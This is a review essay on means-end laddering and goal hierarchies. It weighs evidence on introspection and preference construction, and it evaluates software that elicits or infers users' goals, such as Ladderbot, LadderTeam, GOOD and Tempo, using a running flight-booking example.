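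In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 49 students to read one of two labels for a mouthwash that was supposed to prevent sore throats. One carried the slogan "No burn - still kills the germs" and the other "It burns – but it kills the germs". Students who read that it burned considered it more harmful, and those who considered it more harmful also considered it more effective. But a burning sensation might suggest a strong ingredient. The researchers recognised this problem and designed their fifth study around a drawback that had nothing to do with the benefit. They report that all five studies supported the prediction.

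If these effects are real, an assistant should be careful about asking users how well a means works. The consultant might rate the direct flight as a mediocre way of getting home before bedtime because it also prevents missed connections, even though the timetable shows that it lands in plenty of time. It makes more sense to take the landing time from the timetable and ask the consultant how much each end matters. Laddering might even cause the problem, since each further reason the assistant draws out could make the earlier ones seem weaker. Low ratings of the flight on each end don't make it a poor choice, because a means that serves two ends moderately well can be better than one that serves a single end perfectly.

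### Strivings and the conflicts between them

Robert Emmons collected people's personal strivings by having them complete the sentence "I typically try to…" many times. A striving such as being a dependable friend is never finished, unlike making a booking.

A striving is something a person typically tries to do, but it isn't necessarily an end, because they may do it for a further reason. For example, someone who typically tries to appear calm in meetings may do so to win colleagues' respect. An assistant that started from a list of strivings would still have to ask why the person has each one.

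In 1988, Emmons and Laura King had undergraduates compare their own strivings in pairs and judge whether success in one would help or harm the other. Students whose strivings conflicted more reported more negative moods and more physical complaints. They were also less likely to act on the strivings that conflicted, and spent more time thinking about them. The results are correlations, so unhappiness may also lead people to see their goals as incompatible.

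This kind of comparison produces sideways links between ends, whereas a ladder has only upward links. An assistant could work out some conflicts without sideways links, such as today's clash between family life and being reliable at work. Other conflicts are permanent. A job that requires travel most weeks will limit the consultant's evenings at home whatever flights are available, and the assistant could not detect this from any single booking. It would have to ask the consultant to compare the two ends directly, as Emmons and King asked their participants to do.

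Laboratory evidence on how goal conflict changes behaviour is less reliable. Data Colada, a blog on which behavioural scientists re-examine published findings, repeated an experiment in which some participants wrote about a conflict between their goals and then browsed books. In the original, writing about conflict made people browse for longer when the researchers had presented the browsing as work, a medium-sized effect (standardised difference of 0.58). The replication, with about five times as many observations, found no such effect, and the difference went slightly the other way. This is a reason not to build an assistant around any single small experiment on goals, although the experiment did not test strivings or dilution.

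There is less evidence on how long strivings last than their definition suggests. Emmons and King found that their participants' ratings of conflict were fairly stable a year later, but this does not show that people kept the same strivings. *The Take Control Course* cites a review by Uithol and colleagues concluding that higher elements of an action hierarchy last longer or are more stable than lower ones, but that review was about how the brain organises movements. Sapkota and colleagues, whose system infers strivings from computer use, say that they would need a longer study to find out whether the strivings remain stable over months.

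An assistant could reasonably check the lower parts of the graph more often than the top. The child's bedtime will get later and eventually stop mattering, while family life will probably still matter. But the assistant should not treat the top as permanent, especially after an event such as a divorce or a new job.

### Why the hierarchy is not strict

In a strict hierarchy, every link leads upwards and eventually reaches an end. Psychologists have doubted for decades that goals are so orderly. In a 1996 review of research on goals, Austin and Vancouver observed that links between goals run in many directions, and that some researchers therefore prefer the terms "weak hierarchies" or "heterarchies". Van Rekom and Wierenga cite this observation in *Means-End Relations* (2002) to support their own doubts, which led them to test whether means-end links have a direction at all.

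They also point to loops in published laddering data. In a study of people's reasons for losing weight, self-esteem, confidence and achievement formed a loop. In a study of recycling, saving the environment and avoiding landfills were each a means to the other. Such studies pool many people's answers, so the links in a loop may come from different people.

Still, a single person's wants can easily form a loop. The consultant might want to sleep well in order to work well, and to work well in order to sleep without worrying. Every want in a loop serves another, so an assistant that followed the arrows would never reach an end. Adding times removes the loop, since tonight's sleep helps tomorrow's work, which helps tomorrow night's sleep. But the chain then goes on indefinitely, and the assistant still doesn't know whether the consultant cares about sleep, work or both for their own sake.

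A want can also be a means and an end at once. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* describes people as intrinsically motivated when they experience pursuing a goal as an end in itself, so that the benefits are inseparable from the activity. Psychologists call this "means-end fusion". The paper investigates whether people abandon their New Year's resolutions partly because they lack this motivation.

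The consultant may read bedtime stories both to help the child learn to read and because it is the best part of the day. In the graph, the stories would have an arrow to the child's reading and would count only as a means. Once the child could read well, an assistant might conclude that the stories were no longer needed and start booking later flights. To avoid this, it would have to record, for every node, whether the user would still want it if it led to nothing else.

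## Do ladders record people's reasons or produce them?

In a study of salty snacks, one woman preferred flavoured chips for their strong taste. Her ladder ran from strong taste to eating less, not getting fat, a better figure and finally self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman present this as an example of what laddering can uncover. She may choose the chips to look after her figure, or she may just like them and have found a respectable reason when asked. An assistant that relied on the ladder might offer her plain rice cakes, because they would do more for her figure.

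The interviewer's questions may have pushed her answers towards more abstract values, she may not have known why she chose the chips, or she may have worked out a preference on the spot. Each possibility has its own evidence, and each affects a different part of the graph.

### Does "why" create the upward order?

In a laddering interview, each answer becomes the subject of the next question, so the answers can only move from means to ends. Someone who thinks looking good makes them confident and confidence makes them look good never gets a natural chance to say both. Van Rekom and Wierenga argue that a table of mostly one-way links is therefore poor evidence that people's wants form a hierarchy. They find it more telling that any links run backwards at all. When Pieters and colleagues interviewed people about losing weight, almost as many answers led from self-esteem to physical appearance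 as the other way round. The same data contained the loop of self-esteem, confidence and achievement mentioned earlier.

Van Rekom and Wierenga tested the direction of the links with a method that let people answer both ways. They first held ordinary laddering interviews with 20 Dutch students about future employers and selected the 11 goals that came up most often as ends. They then mailed 1,000 students a questionnaire covering all 55 pairs of these goals, with the two directions of each pair at separate points. For example, a student could mark learning something as a means to personal development and, elsewhere, personal development as a means to learning something. The analysis used the 136 questionnaires with complete answers.

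If means-end links had a clear direction, many students would accept a link one way and few would accept its reverse. Instead, the more students accepted a link, the more tended to accept the opposite one, although the correlation was weak (0.28). The results for individual pairs were mixed:

| Link | Students who accepted it | Students who accepted the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Performing properly → getting far in your career | 88% | 38% |
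| Learning something → personal development | 100% | 74% |
| Being motivated → feeling fine | 96% | 90% |
| Performing properly → satisfaction | 93% | 89% |

So most students did see a direction between good work and a career. They saw much less of one between motivation and feeling fine.

A correlation across pooled answers could hide students who each had a strict hierarchy but disagreed about its direction. Van Rekom and Wierenga therefore also fitted a statistical model to each student's answers, allowing for how readily the student accepted links in general and how often each goal served as a means or an end. On average, accepting a link multiplied the odds of accepting its reverse by about 3.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 77%. Of the 126 students whose answers the model could fit, 56% leaned towards two-way links and 36% towards one-way links.

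Students varied a lot around the average. In a separate test, van Rekom and Wierenga compared each student's number of two-way links with the number in 10,000 random sets of answers that had the same totals. Only 10 of 121 students had significantly more two-way links than expected by chance, and luck alone would produce at least six such students. The tendency became clear only when they combined all the students' results.

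They found the same tendency among employees of a Dutch software company, who judged goals such as making a profit, cooperating and satisfying the client. Across three versions of this questionnaire, each with eight goals, opposite links correlated at 0.26, 0.37 and 0.43, and accepting a link raised the odds of its reverse roughly five- to tenfold. The journal version of the work, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (van Rekom and Wierenga, 2007), concludes that researchers should test for a hierarchy instead of assuming one.

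Phillips and Reynolds have defended the method by arguing that some of the unfavourable results come from studies that break its assumptions. There are also reasons to be cautious about this questionnaire. The students accepted about 74% of the links offered, which suggests that many marked anything that sounded plausible. They also judged pairs of abstract goals without a particular occasion in mind, whereas a good laddering interview starts from a real one. And someone can agree that feeling fine is a means to staying motivated without wanting to feel fine for that reason. The questionnaire therefore shows that people believe many goals promote each other, but not which goals they pursue as means to others. Still, these objections don't explain the backward links in ordinary interviews, where the questions discourage such links.

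In the flight graph, the direction of the lower links is fairly certain. A direct flight gets the consultant home earlier, but getting home earlier does not make a flight direct. The direction is much less certain higher up. Being reliable at work keeps the consultant in a job that supports the family, and a settled family life may make the consultant more reliable at work. The value at the top could therefore depend on where the interview happened to start, with family life at the top if it started from the meeting and work if it started from bedtime.

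A goal's height on the map is also a poor guide to its importance. Van Rekom and Wierenga had the students rate each goal's importance from 1 to 7. Getting far in your career was near the top of the map from the interviews but received the lowest rating, 5.39. Satisfaction was near the bottom but received the second highest, 6.42. Importance had almost no correlation with height (−0.09) but correlated at 0.74 with the number of links, in either direction, that a goal had in the questionnaire. These figures are rough because they cover only about ten goals, but they give an assistant a reason to ask how much each end matters instead of inferring it from the graph.

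Van Rekom and Wierenga suggest that the top of a ladder might mislead because an interview may soon reach the goal most connected to everything else. If the interviewer keeps asking why, the respondent has to move on to something less central, and the last rungs may reflect the interviewer's persistence more than the respondent's wants. Van Rekom and Wierenga still recommend laddering as a way to get people to say what seems self-evident to them, but they advise trusting a ladder more on whether two ideas are connected than on which one ranks higher.

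### Do people know why they chose?

Even a link with a clear direction could be false if people don't know what led them to choose. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asking 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

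Another of their experiments is closer to an interview about a brand. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words. One pair, "ocean" and "moon", was meant to make the students more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average rate of the intended answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Yet students almost never mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box, and any of these reasons could have become the bottom of a ladder.

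The students' explanations could also have been true. If 10% of students would have given the intended answer without a cue, about half of those who gave it after the cue did not need the cue. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the hidden influence may have been only one of several causes, and that people may often have been right to think another mattered more. They also acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

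People can also get the direction of a link wrong. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold and intolerant in the other. Students who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. A ladder built from their answers would show this link in the wrong direction.

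Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for a reason judge what would plausibly lead someone to make that choice, rather than remembering how they decided. They base this judgment mostly on ideas they share with the people around them. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people may have just asked themselves why people enjoy parties.

This explanation implies that a stranger should be able to guess the reasons equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and judge the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each detail had affected their judgements, and people who had not seen the file guessed the effects.

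For judgements of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94, but the outsiders' guesses did slightly better, at 0.98. For how much they liked the applicant, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders were no better. The two groups agreed closely with each other, both when they were right and when they were wrong. However, each correlation compares only five averages, which are weak evidence about any individual's self-knowledge. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

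Nisbett and Wilson's claim is also narrower than people often assume. They deny that people can observe how an influence produced a choice, but they accept that people know a great deal about their own history, sensations, feelings and plans, and more than an observer would. So the consultant can reliably report wanting to be home for bedtime, but not whether that want led to last month's booking. The nodes in the graph are therefore more reliable than the claim that they explain past behaviour.

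Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's research, despite the fame of Nisbett and Wilson's paper. They had developed an experiment that could catch individuals giving reasons for choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it.

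People noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everything they said afterwards. They were no more likely to notice a switch when the two faces looked very different. Their explanations for switched faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had really chosen. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, while others clearly described the original, such as by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the switched photo was not smiling. Petter Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice "choice blindness". Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out that people noticed but were afraid to speak up.

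The effect also occurs with products. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had participants choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched them, and asked participants to sample their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they did not make, but not that people invent their reasons when nobody has tricked them, though Johansson and colleagues note that one could draw that radical conclusion. The choices were also quick and unimportant, whereas a parent would probably notice if an assistant switched a flight that landed before bedtime for one that landed after it. The practical danger is that an assistant with a faulty record asks the consultant why they chose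 an aisle seat in March, when they had asked for a window, gets a convincing answer and adds it to the graph.

Reynolds and Gutman describe a technique that compares how people rank brands with how they rate each brand on every rung of their ladder, to find which rung best matches their preferences. The results showed that people are not especially good at recognising which rung that is, or whether they are judging by attributes, consequences or values. Reynolds and Gutman concluded that researchers should be suspicious of surveys that rely on people's own ratings. An assistant should be equally careful with a user who says "I choose flights for my family" but in practice chooses them by price.

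### When self-reports are accurate

The strongest recent evidence is more favourable. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two rental homes. The homes differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Each person then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the person's choices.

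The two sets of weights correlated on average at 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study where people chose between real films. About half the people in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also argue that research in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighs up all the attributes. Only 40% of their participants did so, and the rest took shortcuts.

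The researchers then repeated Nisbett and Bellows's comparison with outsiders. They showed each outsider all of one person's choices and paid the outsider for guessing the weights accurately. The choosers still did better, although they weren't paid for accuracy. Morris and colleagues report that the choosers' accounts explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the outsiders' guesses did for homes, and five times as much for films. They also asked 147 decision researchers to predict the average correlation for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

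The conditions favoured accurate answers because the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, the attributes were in plain view, and the questions came straight after the choices. Nisbett and Wilson themselves say people should be right when the real influence is plausible and easy to notice, and there are few other plausible explanations. The size of a home meets these conditions well, whereas position on a table meets none of them.

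However, Morris and colleagues asked what people had weighed, not why it mattered to them. Someone who correctly reports that size counted for a lot has given the bottom rung of a ladder. The study doesn't test whether they would also be right that a larger home serves their family life. If the consultant says that arrival time matters more than price, an assistant has reasonable grounds to believe it, especially just after a booking. It has less evidence for the consultant's explanation of why arrival time matters.

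### Can the questions change what someone wants?

People may misreport a preference they already have, but asking for reasons can also change the preference. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students evaluate strawberry jams and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their feelings agreed with the experts less than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Analysing their reasons and evaluating every attribute of every course each moved their choices further from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons may focus on poor criteria and then base their choices on them.

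The students who looked for reasons ended up with different jam preferences from those who did not. This matters for an assistant even though agreement with experts is a questionable standard for jam, since a student can sensibly prefer one that experts dislike. The first reason that comes to mind may be the easiest to put into words. "It was cheaper" is easier to say than "I felt less anxious at that airport", and a user who gives that reason may then start shopping by price.

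Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of this kind need not be harmful, because the new attitude might be better informed and less impulsive. But they argue that it can have bad consequences, since people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. An assistant therefore has a reason not to ask people to explain every small choice. If the consultant is happy with the usual breakfast, building a ladder about it may do more harm than good.

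Some psychologists and economists go further and argue that people often have no settled preference until a question makes them construct one. *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020), a lecture for a course on psychology and economics, covers Nisbett and Wilson's work together with "coherent arbitrariness", the idea that an irrelevant number can shift how much people will pay for something while the prices they give for related things still fit together. A ladder could be coherent in the same way. If the woman in the snack study had begun with an arbitrary remark about strong taste, each later answer could still follow reasonably from the one before, so the ladder's coherence would not be evidence that its first step was right.

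Showing users their graph and asking whether it is correct may not catch such errors, because people tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. The values at the top of a ladder are often vague and flattering in this way. All the complete ladders in Reynolds and Gutman's invented wine-cooler data ended in accomplishment, family, belonging or self-esteem, and few people would deny caring about any of them. If the assistant says "You value being there for the people you love", the consultant will probably agree, but so would almost any other user.

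An assistant can test whether a user's agreement with their graph is meaningful by mixing in parts of a stranger's. If the user accepts the stranger's ends as readily as their own, their agreement is very weak evidence that the graph records their reasons. The assistant can also ask about a specific tradeoff that the user could easily reject, such as "Would you risk a missed connection to be home by bedtime?" A user who says yes has committed to that tradeoff, rather than just agreeing that being home matters.

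### Causes and reasons people stand by

Suppose the consultant began booking direct flights because the airline's website lists them first. Months later, an assistant asks why, and the consultant mentions the child's bedtime. The bedtime didn't cause the habit, but the consultant may mean it as a reason to keep the habit and may want future bookings to follow it. A causal reason led to the choice, while an endorsed reason is one the person accepts, on reflection, as a good reason for it. A reason can be either or both.

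In the stocking experiment, position influenced the shoppers' choices, but none of them would have asked an assistant to buy whichever pair was on the right. A model fitted to their purchases might make better predictions by learning the effect of position, but an assistant that shopped for them should ignore position.

The distinction answers part of the evidence on self-knowledge, because a reason can be a useful instruction for future choices even if it doesn't explain past ones. But some ladders are still unreliable, because people can endorse a reason when it is flattering, when the interviewer suggested it, or when they haven't thought about what acting on it would make them give up. As with the coffee drinkers in the previous section, an assistant that suggests reasons the user hasn't given could lead the user both to agree with them and to act accordingly.

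Because the two kinds of reason differ, an assistant needs to know what it is using a ladder for. If it wants to predict what the consultant will book, it can test the ladder against choices it did not use to build it. The most informative choices are those where the reasons point to different flights, as on the day of the late direct flight. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper about training people to introspect, proposes a similar check of whether the weights people report match the weights revealed by their choices. The assistant should also check whether the consultant's ladder predicts better than a guess about what parents in general would do. If it doesn't, the interview may have collected only common knowledge about parents.

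The assistant needs different evidence to record what the consultant stands by. It can ask again a few weeks later in different words, without showing the earlier answer. It can also show the consultant what the reason implies, for example that getting home by bedtime would have meant paying £90 more on two trips last month. If the consultant still gives the reason and accepts the cost, the assistant can rely on that reason more than on one given in a single interview.

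The two uses also call for different responses when what people say conflicts with what they choose. Suppose the consultant says that bedtime comes first but has chosen a later, cheaper flight on six of the last eight trips. To predict the next choice, the assistant should give bedtime less weight. As a record of what the consultant stands by, the ladder could still be right, because people fall short of their own standards, and the consultant may want help with this. Or the consultant may have said what they thought a parent ought to say. The assistant can't tell which from the ladder or the booking log alone, so it should show the consultant both and ask which one to follow on the next booking.

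## Can an assistant build the hierarchy itself?

A human interviewer would take too long to ladder every part of a user's life, but software could ask the questions instead. Researchers have tried this, and they have also tried skipping the interview and having software pick up the user's goals from ordinary conversation or infer them from what the user does on a computer.

### Interviews by software

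Ladderbot is a chatbot from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that conducts laddering interviews without a language model. It uses a few rules to choose among 29 ready-made questions and prompts that suit almost any subject. In *Designing AI-Based Systems for Qualitative Data Collection and Analysis*, Rietz (2021) describes how it works and tests it in interviews about why people use their smartphones.

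The user names three functions they often use, such as messaging, and Ladderbot asks why they use one of them. It follows the answer with up to two more "why" questions. It then uses three of Reynolds and Gutman's techniques in random order, asking why the user doesn't do something else, what they would do without the function, and whether their preferences have changed. After each, it either asks why again or repeats the user's answer and asks them to clarify it. Once the user has answered three questions about a function, they can type "stop" to move to the next one.

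Rietz compared Ladderbot with two online forms. The 256 people in the analysis were mostly students in Germany. Those who used Ladderbot took about 17 minutes and gave 29 answers on average, while those who filled in a form took about 8 minutes and gave 13. KIT's *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022), which announces the journal version of the study, reports that Ladderbot users gave twice as many answers, each about 30% longer.

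Much of the difference in the number of answers could come from the design. The forms required three answers per function and had room for three more, so a person had to choose to continue. Ladderbot kept asking until it ran out of questions or the person chose to stop. The longer answers are better evidence that people engaged with the chatbot, although they were about eight words long instead of six. The averages also leave out the 29% of people who started one of the three versions but never finished.

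Rietz concludes that Ladderbot's ladders reached values less often than those from the forms, and reports 739 links leading to values for Ladderbot and 1,423 for the forms. But only 85 people used Ladderbot and 171 used a form, so both methods produced between eight and nine such links per person. Even the per-person figures don't settle which method reached values more often, because a long ladder that reaches a value adds more links than a short one. Ladderbot also used some of its questions to ask what could go wrong with a function. The answers revealed worries about losing control of personal information, which the forms did not ask about.

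Ladderbot's rules react to little in an answer besides a "no" or a very short reply, while a language model can ask about what the person has just said. In 2025, Hanschmann and colleagues used LadderChat, a system based on a language model, to interview people about smartwatches. *LadderTeam* calls this work preliminary but supportive of the idea, and adds a second model to check the interviewer.

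A LadderTeam interview begins with a vague comment about a piece of software. The interviewer, a language model, offers four possible meanings and the user picks one. Every round after that has the same steps:

1. A language model labels the user's answer as an attribute, a consequence or a value.
2. Ordinary program code checks whether the ladder is complete, going round in circles or stuck.
3. The judge, a different language model, scores the last question and answer. It can tell the interviewer to change tactics or return to the subject.
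4. The interviewer writes the next question, and the user answers it.

The code ends the interview when the ladder is at least three steps deep and has at least one attribute, one consequence and one value, with the consequence before the value. The system can also use two other styles of questioning, which have their own labels and stopping rules.

To test the interviewers, the researchers wrote scripts for two difficult users, one reluctant and one terse. Each user gave the next scripted answer when a question built on their own words, and repeated the same unhelpful reply when it was generic. Of 216 interviews, 214 (99.1%) ended normally, but only 175 (81.0%) reached the final answer in the script. Typically, the interviewers that fell short accepted an intermediate reason as the last one. This happened more with the terse user, whose short answers were easy to mistake for conclusions.

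The stopping rule checks only the structure of a ladder, so it can end the questioning while the person still has more to say. If the model labelled "home before bedtime" a value, the ladder "direct flight, lands earlier, home before bedtime" would pass, and the assistant would not learn that family life matters to the consultant. Before stopping, the assistant could ask whether the consultant would still want to be home by bedtime if nothing else depended on it.

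LadderTeam also uses "value" in a different sense from means-end chain theory. Its ladders end in a requirement that software developers can act on, such as adding a patient's height and weight to a table, so the results don't show that LadderTeam can find what someone wants for its own sake. There is also no script for a real user, so an assistant would have no final answer to check its ladder against.

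### Goals picked up in conversation

An assistant that is already helping someone can look for goals in what they say. Ma and colleagues call their method for finding those goals GOOD, short for "goals from open-ended dialogue". Their shopping assistant counts how many of the user's current goals it satisfies.

After each exchange, a language model generates several sets of goals that could explain the conversation so far, including goals the user has only implied. For someone buying cake ingredients, one set might be "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy", and another might replace "no dairy" with "low cost".

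In the more elaborate of GOOD's two versions, the model then compares the sets two at a time. The more likely set gets two winning points and the other gets two losing points. If the sets are equally likely, both get credit for a win, and if they are equally unlikely, both get a loss. A set's score is its winning points divided by all its points, so a set that wins two comparisons and loses one scores 4 / (4 + 2), or about 0.67. The assistant acts on sets with a high score and little uncertainty, and can ask the user about the others. It drops goals that have become unlikely or been achieved.

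Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while asking a model for the most likely one worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates, the paired method was right only a third of the time, about the same as the alternatives. The questions were not about users' goals, but the results suggest that proposing the right goal is harder than recognising it. Comparing candidates cannot recover a goal that none of them mentions, such as the child's bedtime in the consultant example.

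The full system helped simulated users with grocery shopping, household tasks and programming, and language models judged the results. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than assistants that worked from the whole conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost. This result is modest because the researchers tried several versions. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but the scoring penalised any assistant that did not display its goals, and the other assistants had none to display. Ma and colleagues say this gap is "expected by design".

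GOOD's list of goals is made for one conversation. The system removes each goal once the assistant achieves it, and clears the whole list if the conversation becomes too long for the model. This works for a single task like baking a cake, but the consultant will still want to be home before bedtime next week, so an assistant would need to keep that goal after the conversation ends.

### Users who don't know yet

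Interviews and conversations both depend on the user having preferences to report. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often know too little about a subject to have formed any. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots can state a budget but may never have heard of lug depth, which affects what terrain the boots are safe on.

Their benchmark, CoShop, tests shopping agents on simulated users of this kind. The user can answer questions about some features immediately, has to see examples before forming a view on others, and needs an explanation for the rest. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent recommends five items and the user picks one, based only on the preferences they have formed. The agent succeeds if the user picks the item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

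Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had all the user's preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to find them out. Part of that drop comes from having only five turns. The other cause is that users needed examples or explanations for some features. GPT-5.2 succeeded 27.7% of the time with such users, compared with 57.0% with users who could answer any question. None of the five agents exceeded 56% on clothes, films or books.

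The agents asked many questions and showed many items but never offered explanations, so their users never formed the preferences that required an explanation. When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models have since overtaken all five, so the exact scores may be out of date. Some good questions may also have received no credit, because the model that matched questions to features was right only 74% of the time.

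To check that real people behave like this, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. This shows that help lets people give an answer, but it doesn't show that they would give the same answer a week later.

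The consultant might likewise have no view on a 40-minute connection until the assistant explains that a later flight could still get them home that night. If the assistant asked a laddering question before explaining this, the consultant would guess or express a general dislike of connections.

In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train language models to help people discover what they want. Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from broad to specific. For a poem, the wishes might be "includes an animal", then "includes a pet", then "includes a cat". The user can ask for a pet only after the assistant has asked about one or put one in a draft, and can discover the wish for a cat only after the wish for a pet. Several near misses can also make the user aware of a wish. During training, the model earns one point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to one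 point for a long response.

In creative writing, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a discovery score of 45.2 out of 100 after this training, compared with 39.0 when it was instructed to help users explore. Instructions alone made another small model, Llama 3.1, worse, because it asked clarifying questions that its users could not answer. The evidence from real people is less clear. In a study with 75 writers, 84% of those using the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% of those using the original model, which is a difference of one person if the study's three groups were equal in size.

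The tree in DiscoverLLM is a hierarchy of Kelly's kind, not a means-end hierarchy, because a cat is a kind of pet and not a means of getting one. But showing concrete options could help with laddering too. A consultant who can't say why landing time matters may find it easier to explain a choice between two real flights.

Showing users options can influence their answers, just as suggesting a reason can. Kim and colleagues assume that a user who discovers a wish was already disposed towards it, but acknowledge that someone with no initial direction may construct their wishes from whatever the assistant offers.

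### Goals inferred from what people do

Tempo, the Stanford system that infers strivings from screenshots, needs no conversation at all during the day. It builds a hierarchy with four levels, which Sapkota and colleagues illustrate with the first author's own computer use:

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | One event on the screen | Browsing YouTube search results for classical music |
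| Action | A run of events with a single aim | Watching classical music performances |
| Activity | Actions that recur and share a motive | Managing homesickness and cultural identity |
| Striving | A long-term pursuit behind several activities | Preserving cultural identity and family connections while living abroad |

A model that can read images first transcribes the screenshots into operations. A language model then groups these into actions, starting a new action whenever the person's aim seems to change, even if they stay in the same application. For example, it combined a message to a friend about football, a search for "Gareth Bale retirement" and a Wikipedia biography of the player into one action.

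The model groups actions that are similar or happen close together into proposed activities, and compares each group with the activities it already has. It then proposes strivings, merging those that overlap and splitting those that are too broad. It also uses a self-description the user writes beforehand by answering 12 questions about their roles, routines, worries and priorities. The questions don't ask users to list their goals.

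Each level goes further beyond the evidence. The screenshots show that someone watched a concert, but homesickness is the model's explanation, and another person with the same viewing history might just love the music. Sapkota and colleagues therefore let users rewrite, merge or remove strivings and activities, and move an activity to another striving. In one case, Tempo had filed some administrative messages under the activity of building a professional community. When the first author removed that activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two strivings into one.

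Tempo keeps the user's edits as constraints on everything it infers later. It prompts the language model to respect them, and separate code blocks any change to an entry the user has edited, so the model can't restore its own wording.

#### A week with 14 people

Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people to run Tempo on their own laptops for a week, and 14 provided enough data. Three versions used the same screenshots: the full system, one without the self-description, and one with neither the self-description nor the hierarchy. Participants then rated the strivings from −3 to +3, without knowing which version had produced them.

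The table gives the average change in rating, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets:

| Change to the system | Rating of single strivings | Rating of the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the hierarchy | +0.05 (−0.20 to 0.26) | +0.72 (0.10 to 1.34) |
| Adding the self-description | +0.29 (0.03 to 0.57) | +0.24 (−0.45 to 0.93) |

The hierarchy produced sets of strivings that represented people better, but it did not significantly improve individual strivings. Participants considered about 80% of the strivings accurate with or without the hierarchy. It made the most difference when participants judged whether the set reflected what mattered to them, and not just what they did. The average answer was 0.07 without the hierarchy and 0.79 with it. One participant said many of the strivings generated without the hierarchy were just things they did, like watching YouTube videos.

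Even 0.79 is a modest score on a scale that goes up to 3, and the intervals are wide enough that the effect could be much smaller. The version without the hierarchy used only the observations that fit into the model's memory at once, so it may have lost parts of the week that the hierarchy kept in condensed form. If so, a good summary might have helped as much as the hierarchy did. No version combined the self-description with plain screenshots, so the study can't show how much 12 questions would help an assistant without a hierarchy.

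Participants also edited their strivings in two views. One showed each striving with the activities and actions beneath it, and the other showed it with the raw screenshots. Of the 14 participants, 93% said the hierarchical view gave them enough insight into why the system had produced each goal, compared with 43% for the screenshot view.

However, the two views showed different strivings. Those in the hierarchical view came from the full system, while those in the screenshot view came from the version with neither hierarchy nor self-description. People may find the reasoning behind a striving clearer when they like the striving. But participants rated the two versions' strivings about equally accurate, and the views differed most on transparency and the usefulness of the evidence, where the middle levels ought to help. Using the same strivings in both views would settle whether the views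 themselves caused the difference in ratings.

The hierarchical view took longer to use, and two participants preferred the screenshots. Others could see that a striving was wrong but did not know what to replace it with, and one asked for several alternatives to choose from. The study had only one editing session, so it did not test whether people's corrections improved later strivings.

#### Where Tempo goes wrong

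Tempo sometimes merged unrelated activities because they looked alike or happened at about the same time. A consultant who books flights home and answers clients' emails in the same hour every Thursday might find both under a striving about work, even though the flights are personal.

The model could also give the user's self-description too much weight. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer". This kind of mistake is hard for the model to catch because it interprets the user's behaviour in light of the self-description, and the behaviour then seems to support that description.

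Several participants accepted strivings they found validating without checking the evidence, which fits the Barnum effect and casts some doubt on the 80% accuracy figure.

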